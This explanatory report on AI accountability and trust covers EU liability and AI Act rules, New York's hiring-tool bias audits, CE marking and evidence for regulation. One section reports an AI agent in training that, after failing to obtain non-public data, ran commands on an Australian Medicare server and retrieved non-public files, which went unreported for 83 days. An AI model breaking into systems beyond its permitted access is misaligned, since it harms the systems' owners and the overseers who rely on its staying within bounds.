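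The revised Product Liability Directive remains in place and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses or has broken mandatory safety rules designed to prevent that kind of damage. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help an injured person win a claim.

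The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination. If an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient the wrong dose, the patient has a much better claim than before. The shopkeeper has no claim under this directive because the shopkeeper's only loss, the loan, is purely financial.

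### New York's bias audits

New York City has tried a simpler form of accountability with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity no more than a year before using it, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

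The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 200 of 500 male applicants (40%) and 120 of 500 female applicants (24%), the ratio for women is 24 ÷ 40 = 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

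Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance in *Null Compliance* (2024) by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports for 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates for 13 (3.3%).

The study couldn't establish how many of the employers that posted nothing were breaking the law. An employer may not use such software, or may have decided that its recruiters rely on it too little for the law to apply, a judgement that the law largely leaves to employers. It may also be breaking the law. These cases look the same from outside, and Wright and colleagues named the situation "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may really have produced such even results, or employers with worse results may have found reasons not to publish.

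In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the city's enforcement. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, and had received two in two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring software, three quarters of their calls were misdirected.

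The city had an actor, a published account and a penalty, but hardly any forum. Complaints are a poor way to find employers who don't post notices, because candidates who see no notice have no reason to suspect that software rejected them. The AI Act guards against this better. Its authorities can inspect companies without waiting for a complaint, its fines are far higher, and lawmakers listed credit scoring as high-risk instead of letting each bank decide. Providers still have some discretion, because they can conclude that their system falls under an exception to the list.

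### When the nearest human takes the blame

Accountability systems can also hold the wrong person responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control over a failure takes the blame for it, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

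One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and made it worse. Much of the blame fell on them, although the design of the control room had misled them.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 fits the pattern, but it also shows that the human may share the fault. An Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. The safety driver had been watching a video on her phone. Federal investigators criticised her inattention, but also Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and its failure to guard against the complacency that comes with automation. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber had no criminal liability. They charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023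 and received three years' probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, but only the driver was convicted of a crime.

If an investigation finds that a bank turned away 300 sound applicants, the loan officer's name will be on many of the refusals. None will name the people who gave him four minutes per file, bought the AI system and left its error rate for self-employed applicants out of his training. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes how a person can remain formally responsible while relying too heavily on the machine. He blames time pressure and productivity targets as well as individual weakness, and wants agencies to check whether a task allows real scrutiny.

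Better records could make it easier to blame reviewers for their managers' decisions. A biometric log must identify the people who verified a match, but it need not identify the manager who decided how many matches they had to verify in an hour. Banks could correct this imbalance by logging how much time an officer has for each file and who set that limit. An investigator could then see whether the officer neglected the job or never had enough time to do it properly.

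### Eighty-three days without a report

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was training broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The agent then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or other personal information. The model was for internal use only. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that it lacked the safeguards of the company's public products.

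| Australian date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 92 |

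A forum can't hold a company to account for something it hasn't heard of. For 83 days, the agency didn't know that its server had a security hole that anyone might use, though OpenAI knew for at least the last 29 of those days. An early report would have let the agency close the hole sooner and look for other intruders while the traces were fresh. It would also have given the government the chance to ask questions while OpenAI was still investigating.

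OpenAI sent its email to an address for tips from the public, where it sat unread for a day and a half. The government then took more than a week to tell the Prime Minister's office. A reporting duty therefore has to specify who receives the report and how quickly they must respond, as well as a deadline for the company. Article 73 of the AI Act does this by requiring providers to report to the market surveillance authority, which must take appropriate measures within seven days.

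If the 15-day limit had applied to OpenAI, it would have expired on 27 August at the latest, two weeks before the email. But Article 73 probably wouldn't have covered the breach even if it had happened in Europe. The article applies to high-risk systems on the EU market, and this agent was an internal model. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a product's release. Reading a server's program files might not count as a "serious incident" either, if it didn't seriously harm anyone's rights, health or property. The Act has a separate reporting duty for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but it is unclear how far that duty covers models that have never been on sale. A time limit that starts when a company becomes aware of a breach also wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI's documented discovery, and it gives companies that monitor their agents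 badly more time to report what those agents do.

Accountability worked faster after the news came out. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach at the United Nations in late September, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that he criticised the company's response. Within a week, OpenAI had apologised and published its own account. On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the absence of its chief executive, Sam Altman, spared the company some of the attention. If publicity is part of the penalty, as Bovens suggests, a company that can choose who appears has some control over the size of the penalty.

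OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) promises to "take accountability" partly by helping Australia develop ways to disclose and handle such incidents. That may be useful, but it isn't accountability in Bovens's sense, because it concerns future policy and OpenAI offered it voluntarily. The parliamentary hearing comes much closer to that sense. The government now plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027, and could use it to require the kind of report that OpenAI was slow to make.

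### Whether accountability changes trust

The same statement has a section on rebuilding trust with Australians, but an apology doesn't always rebuild trust. In 2004, Peter Kim and colleagues published experiments in which participants judged an accountant who was applying for a job and had been accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation was incompetence, but less when it was dishonesty. By analogy, Australians might forgive OpenAI more readily for failing to control an agent than for keeping quiet about it, though experiments about an accountant are limited evidence about an AI company.

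The best evidence on redress concerns fairness rather than trust. In 2023, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues showed 267 people a loan decision made with an algorithm, varying whether applicants received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the process and whether they could contest the result. The chance to contest the decision made the process seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. Human oversight had no detectable effect. People who think a process is fair may also trust the lender more, but the study didn't establish this. It also tested only the promise of an appeal, not whether appeals corrected mistakes, so a process that rejected every appeal could probably seem just as fair.

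The evidence on penalties is weaker. In the Carnegie Council's *If “trust is a must,” three practical things that AI regulators need* (2022), Hilary Sutcliffe, who directs an initiative on trust in technology governance, argues that people trust regulators most when they can see them enforce the law and punish companies. She cites a British survey in which 82% of people felt more protected when they had heard of the regulator. This is only a correlation, and it concerns awareness of the regulator rather than of its penalties. She also warns that companies often treat large fines as a cost of doing business. Of the 15 company professionals McCormack and colleagues interviewed, seven thought that fines or orders to stop an activity were at least somewhat helpful, but five of those seven worried that fines were too low or not effective enough.

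If Sutcliffe is right about visibility, the AI Act is uneven. The AI Office must publish its decisions, including the names of the companies and any penalties. National authorities must report their fines to the Commission each year, but Article 99 doesn't require them to tell the public, so the shopkeeper might never hear that the supervisor had fined her bank.

A well-publicised fine on a bank could raise trust in the supervisor and lower trust in the bank. The loss of trust in the bank would be reasonable, since it has turned out to be less trustworthy than people thought. But the fine might also make people suspicious of banks that had done nothing wrong. A survey of trust in "AI" alone would not separate these effects. Researchers could instead show people news of a fine, an audit or a successful appeal, and separately measure their trust in the company concerned, its competitors and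 the regulator.

There is even less evidence on bias audits. Wright and colleagues measured whether employers published audits, not how applicants reacted to them, and their students found the reports hard to locate and use. They found only 18 reports among 391 employers, so few job seekers can have seen one.

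## Conformity assessment, certificates and public trust in regulation

Authorities can investigate an AI system once it is on the market, but the AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to establish beforehand that it meets the Act's requirements. This procedure is called conformity assessment. A system that passes carries the CE mark, which Europeans already know from products such as toys and electrical appliances. The mark is the closest the Act comes to an official statement that an AI system deserves trust. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, however, the provider itself decides whether its system qualifies for the mark.

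### A hiring tool on its way to market

Suppose a software company builds a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Annex III of the Act, as reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, lists systems that "analyse and filter job applications" as high-risk, and the European Commission's guidance page *Employment* gives a ranking tool as an example. Article 6(3) makes an exception for systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but the Commission rules it out in a similar case because the system's recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see.

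From December 2027, the company must therefore go through the full procedure, starting with risk management. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the amended text, requires the company to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse. The company should then remove risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it can't remove, and inform the employers who use the tool.

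Some risk always remains, and Article 9(5) requires that this residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. The article doesn't specify who makes that judgment, but in practice the provider does, because risk management is its duty and no outsider has to approve the result before the system goes on sale.

Article 9 doesn't say how much risk is acceptable either. The company must test the tool against metrics and thresholds it defined beforehand. It can't lower the thresholds after a bad result, but it still chooses them. Suppose it tests the tool on 1,000 qualified applicants, half of them women. The tool shortlists 350 of the men (70%) and 300 of the women (60%), so the impact ratio for women is 60 ÷ 70, or about 0.86. The tool would pass if the company had set its threshold at 0.8, but the company would have to improve it if the threshold were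 0.9.

The same tool might shortlist only 35% of qualified people who have taken more than a year off work. If the company never set a threshold for this group, this result can't make the tool fail. Discrimination law still applies, but it may not cover everyone with a gap in their CV. Applicants bear any remaining risk, but the company accepts it on their behalf and makes money by selling the tool.

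Article 9 also covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or through technical information. If most large employers in a city buy the same tool, an applicant whom it misjudges may be rejected by all of them. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that this kind of shared use, which they called algorithmic monoculture, can make hiring worse overall even when the tool is the most accurate option for each employer. No single developer can design this risk away, so it arguably falls outside Article 9.

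### Standards that are mostly missing

Harmonised standards should eventually leave less to each company's discretion. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement in the Act. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, which helped delay the high-risk rules. By 21 October 2026, according to European Parliament Research, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

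The published standard covers how a provider organises its work, such as who is responsible for testing and how staff document changes. This is useful, but a well-organised company can still build a tool that ranks mothers below fathers. The standards that would cover data, accuracy or human oversight in more detail are among those not yet published.

Even a complete set of standards may not settle what risk is acceptable. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the level. If the AI standards take the same approach, the hiring company will have a better procedure but will still have to decide for itself what risk is acceptable. If they set levels, technical committees will decide how much unfairness job applicants have to put up with. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius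 warned in 2021 that much of the real rule-making under the Act would happen in standardisation, where consumer groups and trade unions have far fewer resources than companies.

### Who makes each judgement

The European Commission's *Article 43* provides for two kinds of assessment for the systems in Annex III. For biometric systems such as face recognition, a provider that hasn't fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications must bring in a notified body. The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires that body to examine the provider's quality management and technical documentation, and to keep monitoring the quality management. For every other use in Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider uses internal control, with no outside assessment, even if no standards exist.

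Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the internal control procedure in half a page. The company verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements, and checks that its design process matches that documentation. Under the 2026 amendment, smaller companies can scale their quality management to their size, although the European Union still expects the rigour needed for compliance.

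The company then draws up a declaration of conformity. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 47 EU Declaration of Conformity* states that the company must keep the declaration for ten years and give authorities a copy on request. Finally, the company adds the CE mark.

| Step | Judgement | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification (Article 6) | Whether the tool is high-risk | The company, though an authority can disagree |
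| Risk management (Article 9) | Which risks matter, and whether the rest is acceptable | The company |
| Harmonised standards (Article 40) | What counts as good practice | Standards committees; the company decides whether to follow them |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Whether the tool meets the requirements | The company |
| Declaration and CE mark (Articles 47 and 48) | Whether to vouch for the tool | The company |
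| Inspection after sale | Whether the company was right | The market surveillance authority, if it looks |

The procedure still has some value. A manager who signs a false declaration exposes the company to a fine, and the documents give an inspector something to check. Many ordinary products, including toys, reach the European market in the same way. But toy makers can test whether a part comes off and could choke a child, and most people agree that it shouldn't, whereas people agree much less on how many qualified women a hiring tool may overlook.

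### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

Laux and colleagues argue that the Commission's 2021 draft turned the question of whether an AI system is trustworthy into the question of whether its risks are acceptable. The draft banned systems with "unacceptable" risks and allowed high-risk systems if the remaining risks were acceptable. It presented conformity assessment as the way to ensure a high level of trustworthiness. Acceptable risk had played no part in the Commission's 2020 White Paper but was important in the expert group's ethics guidelines.

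Accepting the risk of using something is different from trusting it. A manager might reasonably accept the risk of a mediocre hiring tool because it saves weeks of work and a rejected candidate can apply elsewhere, but that gives the candidate no reason to trust the tool. A patient could also trust a surgeon completely and still decline an operation because the risk is too high.

Laux and colleagues also object to who judges whether AI risks are acceptable. In debates about risk, some would leave such decisions to experts because laypeople misjudge costs and benefits. Others want the public involved, since knowing more about a technology doesn't entitle anyone to decide which risks other people should accept. The draft AI Act mostly left these decisions to experts, who were largely the developers.

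Their own review shows why simply asking the public wouldn't solve this. In one American study, people judging algorithms that predict reoffending were more troubled when the algorithm missed a future offender than when it wrongly flagged someone harmless. Many criminal justice systems deliberately treat the wrongful flag as the worse error. Most employers and employees in a poll might likewise approve of a hiring tool that treats a small minority badly. Applicants need a say in which errors count, as well as protection from a majority that those errors don't affect.

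### A verdict and a process

They also object that trustworthiness has to be maintained over time through repeated checks and communication, so a single assessment before a product goes on sale cannot establish it. This criticism was too strong even in 2021, because the draft already described risk management as a continuous process and required a new assessment after a substantial modification. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes the resulting process as a cycle in which the first assessment sets a baseline, monitoring tracks whether the AI system still meets it, and a substantial modification triggers a new assessment.

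It is difficult to decide when a system has changed enough to need reassessment. In an example from Ferrario, a hospital uses AI to prioritize emergency patients. After a disease outbreak, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month and adds new fairness constraints, while hospital engineers make changes of their own. The provider says it is still the same system because its accuracy is stable. Many of the doctors think it is a different system and want a full reassessment, which would be expensive.

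The hiring company could have the same argument with its customers. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider planned at the time of the first assessment and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications. If the company wrote there in 2027 that the tool would keep learning from employers' choices, the tool might gradually learn their prejudices without needing a new assessment. Monitoring should catch this, but the company does the monitoring too. The CE mark would look the same three years after the first test, even if the tool had changed.

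The criticisms have therefore fared differently in the law as amended:

| Criticism of the 2021 draft | Position in the amended Act |
|---|---|
| It equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk | Largely survives: Article 9(5) keeps the test, and the Act still doesn't define trustworthiness |
| Developers judge what is acceptable | Survives for hiring, credit scoring and most other uses in Annex III |
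| People affected by decisions have no role | Partly answered: they gain notices, explanations and complaints, but no say on acceptable risk |
| It treats trustworthiness as a single verdict | Applies to the CE mark more than to the duties behind it |
| Providers choose and pay their outside assessors | Survives, but among Annex III uses it matters only for biometrics |

The amended Act also has an advisory forum that includes civil society and industry. The forum offers some participation by advising the Commission and the AI Board on the rules, but it doesn't decide whether a particular hiring tool is good enough.

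### Dividing the work of judging

Ho and Caals, who see the CE mark as a mental shortcut, reject the claim that the Act conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. They argue that nobody has time to evaluate everything they depend on, so a society needs to divide that work efficiently. Providers test, authorities supervise, and everyone else relies on the mark. Relying on it isn't gullible if the arrangement behind it finds untrustworthy providers and holds them to account.

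Medicines show how well this can work. Few people who take an antibiotic have read the clinical trials, and it would waste effort if everyone did. But before a new medicine goes on sale in the EU, a public regulator examines the evidence and can refuse approval. The hiring tool's maker, by contrast, collects the evidence, examines it and approves the result itself. Ho and Caals rightly point out that regulators oversee the CE process, but for hiring tools this oversight mostly begins after the sale.

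Assessment by an outside body doesn't guarantee compliance either. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse secretly filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them with a CE mark after the German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system. The company had kept its paperwork in order for the inspectors. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law of the time gave notified bodies no general duty to inspect devices or make unannounced visits, although they had to act on evidence of a problem. An AI developer could similarly mislead a notified body by showing it only its best test results.

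Laux and colleagues worry that assessors will be lenient with the companies that hire them, and therefore want independent intermediaries. The risk is greater if a few large developers provide most of the assessors' work. The EU AI Act avoids this problem for biometric systems intended for law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities, where a public authority acts as the notified body.

They also suggest that laypeople could judge a developer by its willingness to undergo outside review, which takes less expertise than judging its algorithm. The CE mark makes this harder. The hiring company can pay for an independent audit on top of internal control, but its mark will look the same as that of a competitor that did only a cursory internal check. The company would need a separate label to show the difference.

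### What a mark is worth

A mark should change someone's opinion of a system less when more bad systems get one. Suppose 80 of 100 hiring tools deserve trust, and every assessor approves 76 of those 80. The table shows what happens as assessors get better at rejecting the other 20.

| Assessor | Good tools approved | Bad tools approved | Share of approved tools that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves nearly everything | 76 | 19 | 80% |
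| Stops some bad tools | 76 | 12 | 86% |
| Stops nearly all bad tools | 76 | 2 | 97% |

In the top row, the mark carries no information, because 80% of approved tools are good and 80% of all tools were good before assessment. In the bottom row, the mark justifies much more trust. If *q* is the share of good tools, and the assessor approves a share *a* of the good ones and *b* of the bad ones, then the share of approved tools that are good is *qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*). Nobody knows *b* for internal control under the AI Act, because the procedure doesn't apply to any hiring tool yet.

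A mark can even be a sign of lower trustworthiness if bad companies are more eager to get it. In research published in 2011, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with the TRUSTe privacy seal, then the best known, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The certifier did little checking, and dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. The CE mark partly avoids this problem because it is compulsory, so good companies must get it too. But if every lawful hiring tool has the mark, employers can't use it to choose between them.

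### Whether people notice and believe labels

Job applicants may never see the CE mark. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 48 CE Marking*, a system provided digitally carries a digital mark that people can easily access through its interface or a machine-readable code. For the hiring tool, that interface may well be the recruiter's screen, while applicants upload their CVs through the employer's website.

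Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 129* gives the CE mark's purpose as showing conformity so that AI systems can move freely within the EU's internal market. The mark was not designed to guide members of the public. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, has long complained that shoppers mistake it for a sign of independent testing. If recruiters make the same mistake with AI, they will think an outsider has checked the system that ranks their applicants when only its maker has.

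*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues, 2023) tested labels meant for the public, using interviews with 12 people and a survey of a census-representative sample of 302. A label telling people that an AI system had passed an audit significantly increased their trust and their willingness to use it in both low-stakes and high-stakes scenarios. The effect was stronger when the stakes were high. Interviewees felt that labels could ease their worries about privacy and data protection, but were less convinced that a label could settle whether the system performed well.

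Labels therefore seem to persuade people to trust a system, and they may be most persuasive where a false label would do the most harm. But the scenarios were hypothetical and didn't include a good and a bad system with the same label, so the study can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. A label that raises trust equally in both doesn't make trust better calibrated. People who know only that a system has a label can't tell whether it is good or bad, so the label would probably raise trust in bad systems too, until people had seen enough of the results.

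An experiment could check this by giving recruiters an accurate and an inaccurate ranking tool, each with and without a label, and letting them see some outcomes. If the label made recruiters slower to notice the inaccurate tool's mistakes, the label would be harmful.

*Do citizens trust trustworthy artificial intelligence?* (2023), by Bjorn Kleizen and colleagues, reports two online survey experiments in which members of the public read about government AI projects. Some also read about six kinds of safeguards, including legal compliance, human involvement, non-discrimination and technical robustness. Reading about the safeguards had little or no effect on trust, perceived trustworthiness or support for the projects. People's privacy concerns and their existing trust in government and in AI predicted these attitudes much better.

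The two results may not conflict. A label is quick to understand, and Scharowski's participants were considering whether to use a system themselves. Kleizen's participants were judging projects that a government would run whether they liked it or not, which is closer to a job applicant's position. If that difference explains the results, certification might persuade the employers who buy hiring tools but do little to reassure the people the tools rank.

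### Whether regulation makes people trust AI

The Commission hopes that people might trust AI more simply because they know it is regulated, even if they never notice a conformity mark, much as they board a plane without asking about its maintenance record. Bran Knowles and John Richards developed this idea in *The Sanction of Authority* (2021). They argue that most research on trust in AI concerns users of a particular system, whereas the public encounters AI as something that other people use all around them. Members of the public can't assess each system, so their trust depends on whether rules exist and institutions visibly enforce them. On their account, people need to know that a competent auditor can read a hiring tool's documentation, even if they never read it themselves.

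Knowles and Richards' model fits the applicant's position better than theories about users do, but it is theoretical, and they offer no experiment to test it. It also sets a demanding condition, which is that people must see the institutions working. A law that nobody has heard of, or that nobody enforces, wouldn't be enough.

Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues are more sceptical about how much the law can do. In *Regulating for trust* (2024), they used research on automation to identify 16 factors that affect trust, and asked which of them regulation could influence. They think regulation is more likely to influence some, such as the kinds of task that AI may perform, than others, such as people's awareness of their own complacency. For example, a legislator can ban emotion recognition in job interviews more easily than make a busy recruiter less trusting of AI. Their analysis is also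 conceptual, so it helps researchers choose what to test but doesn't measure any effects.

In surveys, people say that regulation would reassure them. In a survey of 3,513 people in Britain, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in 2025, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. In Gillespie and colleagues' 47-country survey, 70% thought AI needed regulation, while only 43% thought existing laws were adequate. These answers show that people want regulation, which is a good reason for a democracy to provide it, but they are weaker evidence that regulation would increase trust. In Kleizen's study, reassuring participants about legal compliance barely changed their trust.

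More information about regulation can also reduce trust. Laux and colleagues cite Britain's annual reports to Parliament on animal experiments, which seemed to increase mistrust of scientists and drug companies. Someone who has never thought about biased hiring software might start worrying when she hears that it needs a special law. Her trust could fall even though she is now better protected. Whether her lower trust is a mistake would depend on how little she worried before.

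### Trust in the regulator comes first

Studies of risk have repeatedly found that people who trust the institutions managing a technology find its risks more acceptable. Laux and colleagues set out two explanations. Trust may come first, so that people who trust a regulator see less danger in what it permits. Alternatively, people's attitude to the technology may come first, so that those who like it accept its risks and think well of whoever approved it.

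Whether trust in the regulator shapes attitudes to hiring tools, or the reverse, matters for policy. If trust comes first, a regulator that proves its competence could make people more willing to accept the tools. If attitudes come first, someone who hates being ranked by a machine may conclude that a regulator who allows it can't be trusted. In that case, the regulator would do better to look at how the tools treat people than to advertise its own work.

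The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, and both could be partly true. In a 17-country survey published in 2023, Gillespie and colleagues found that belief in current safeguards was the strongest predictor of people's trust in AI, but both explanations predict that correlation. A survey of Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe found that trust in particular institutions to manage AI did not predict support for developing it, which counts somewhat against the first explanation. None of the empirical studies that Laux and colleagues reviewed had participants from the EU.

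Under either explanation, a certificate can increase trust in a tool only if people already trust whoever issued it. The formula for the worth of a mark implies that an applicant should ignore the mark if she believes the assessor approves good and bad tools alike. If she distrusts the company that built the tool, the company's own declaration gives her no new reason to trust the tool, and she has to rely on the authority that might one day inspect it.

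That authority therefore has to be trustworthy before it asks people to trust it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Zainab Alalawi and colleagues, 2024) uses game theory to model users, developers and regulators who each pursue their own interests. In the model, regulators did their job only if they had an incentive to. One incentive that worked, provided that regulation didn't cost too much, was for users to trust AI only when regulators were effective. Real job applicants can't easily withhold their trust in this way, since they may not get a job if they refuse to be ranked. But the model suggests that public scepticism helps to make regulators do their job, which is a reason not to persuade people to trust them too soon.

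European regulators haven't yet been able to show how well they can regulate high-risk AI, because the 2026 amendment postponed the rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly gave the EU more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but those who think it demands too little should also worry about the delay, which postpones the first evidence of whether self-assessment works.

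Article 43(6) lets the Commission require assessment by notified bodies for hiring tools and the other uses in Annex III without a new law. It must first consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether there are enough qualified assessors. To gather evidence on internal control, it could have independent experts retest a random sample of tools that had passed their makers' own assessments. If it published the share that failed, employers and applicants would also know how far they could trust the CE marking.

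## The case for testing the requirements against evidence, and its critics

Independent experts who retested certified hiring tools would learn how many meet the AI Act's requirements, but not whether the requirements do any good. Many researchers want lawmakers to check that too, but they disagree about what to check. Some want proof that a rule makes AI systems safer or fairer. Others want proof that it helps people calibrate their trust, and still others want lawmakers to start from what people say makes them trust a system. These demands require different studies, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

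### Three demands for evidence

The case for testing whether rules make systems safer or fairer is that a useless rule can do harm. Green argues that an appealing but ineffective rule can leave a problem in place while people believe it has been solved. He also sees a double standard, because governments often promote their algorithms as "evidence-based", but policymakers who require human oversight of those algorithms rarely cite evidence that it protects anyone.

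To show that a rule works, researchers have to compare outcomes with and without it. The AI Act will unintentionally allow a rough comparison, because Articles 8 to 15 will largely not apply to scoring systems already on the market in December 2027. Researchers could compare how self-employed applicants fare at banks with exempt systems and at banks with covered ones. Older systems may be worse for other reasons, so the fairest comparison would be between systems launched just before and just after the deadline.

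The case for testing calibration is that overtrust and distrust do harm even when the system is safe. *Trust or Check?* (2026) uses game theory to study trust in AI and warns that technology companies can exploit users who trust too much. A study of calibration has to include wrong outputs, because people who accept every output do well until the system makes a mistake. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026) points out that the Act contains no explicit policy goal for human trust, so there is no target against which a study could show that the Act has failed.

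Li and colleagues make the best case for starting from users. They object that guidelines for trustworthy AI mainly set requirements for developers and providers, and pay too little attention to how end-users come to trust a system. Research on trust could reveal what users expect and worry about. Without it, lawmakers may address concerns that few people have, as when users who want transparency about their data get a label instead. People who have had time to learn about the options, including some whom the system has turned down, would provide better evidence than a quick poll.

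| Demand | Evidence that would support a rule | Evidence that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Rules should make systems safer or fairer | Fewer wrong decisions with the rule than without it | A complete technical file |
| Rules should help people calibrate trust | People get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones | Higher average trust |
| Rules should reflect what people say makes them trust | Informed people, including those refused, want the safeguard and use it | A poll of people who don't know the alternatives |

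A rule can pass one test and fail another. Suppose the data rules lead a developer to add more self-employed borrowers to its training data, which raises the system's accuracy for them from 74% to 85% and makes it fairer. A loan officer who had correctly learned to expect 74%, and isn't told of the change, now trusts the system too little, so his calibration has got worse. A regulator who tested only calibration might conclude that the data rule had failed.

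### What researchers have measured so far

Existing research doesn't give lawmakers ready answers. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) screened 235 papers from two AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, that used the word "trustworthiness", and reviewed the 43 that did more than mention it. It concludes that this research favours technical attributes over social context, such as who gets to define trustworthiness and whose harms count.

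Their own counts fit that conclusion only loosely. Transparency appeared in 21 of the 43 papers, and accountability and explainability in 12 each. Accountability is hardly a technical attribute, and 12 papers were about the trust of citizens, not just users. Safety and reliability appeared in only three papers each, so a lawmaker who wants to know which rules make AI safer won't find much help in these papers.

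The more worrying result is that 34 of the 43 papers did not explicitly verify or validate anything, meaning they did not confirm, by examination or in real use, that a system had the qualities in question. Mehrotra and colleagues later call this "nearly half", but it is 79%. Five of the remaining nine relied on surveys. The review also found researchers confusing measures of trust with measures of trustworthiness. It covers only two conferences and one keyword, so it leaves out most of medicine and aviation, where people have tested humans and machines together for decades.

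Companies are unlikely to supply the missing evidence voluntarily because, as Mehrotra and colleagues observe, unfavourable results would hurt their sales. Regulators will have to require the evidence or collect it themselves.

### Proposals for producing the evidence

Green proposes requiring government agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it, which he calls institutional oversight. The agency would first write a report on whether the algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Some uses would be prohibited however well the algorithm works. For the rest, the answer would depend on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. By trustworthy, Green means that the algorithm gives validated and reliable advice, not that people trust it.

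If a decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is poor, people should decide alone. If it needs little judgement and the algorithm is good, people can leave most of it to the algorithm, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. In mixed cases, Green would have people decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps them.

If the plan includes a human overseer, the agency must also show that people can do the job. Green suggests testing laypeople before practitioners, because experiments with laypeople are quick and cheap and expose the obvious problems. After adoption, the agency keeps monitoring, for example by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group than another.

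The report then goes to the public or to an elected body, and the agency can't use the algorithm without approval. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments that want surveillance technology must report on its uses and effects, and the council discusses the report in public before it votes. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the "notice and comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from anyone and must respond to them.

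Open procedures don't guarantee balanced evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which examines the evidence in public comments to American regulators, warns of "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit. A vendor can send a council 400 pages of test results, far more than a tenants' group may be able to produce. Green's proposal is also limited to public agencies. For a private bank's software, a financial supervisor would have to take the council's place.

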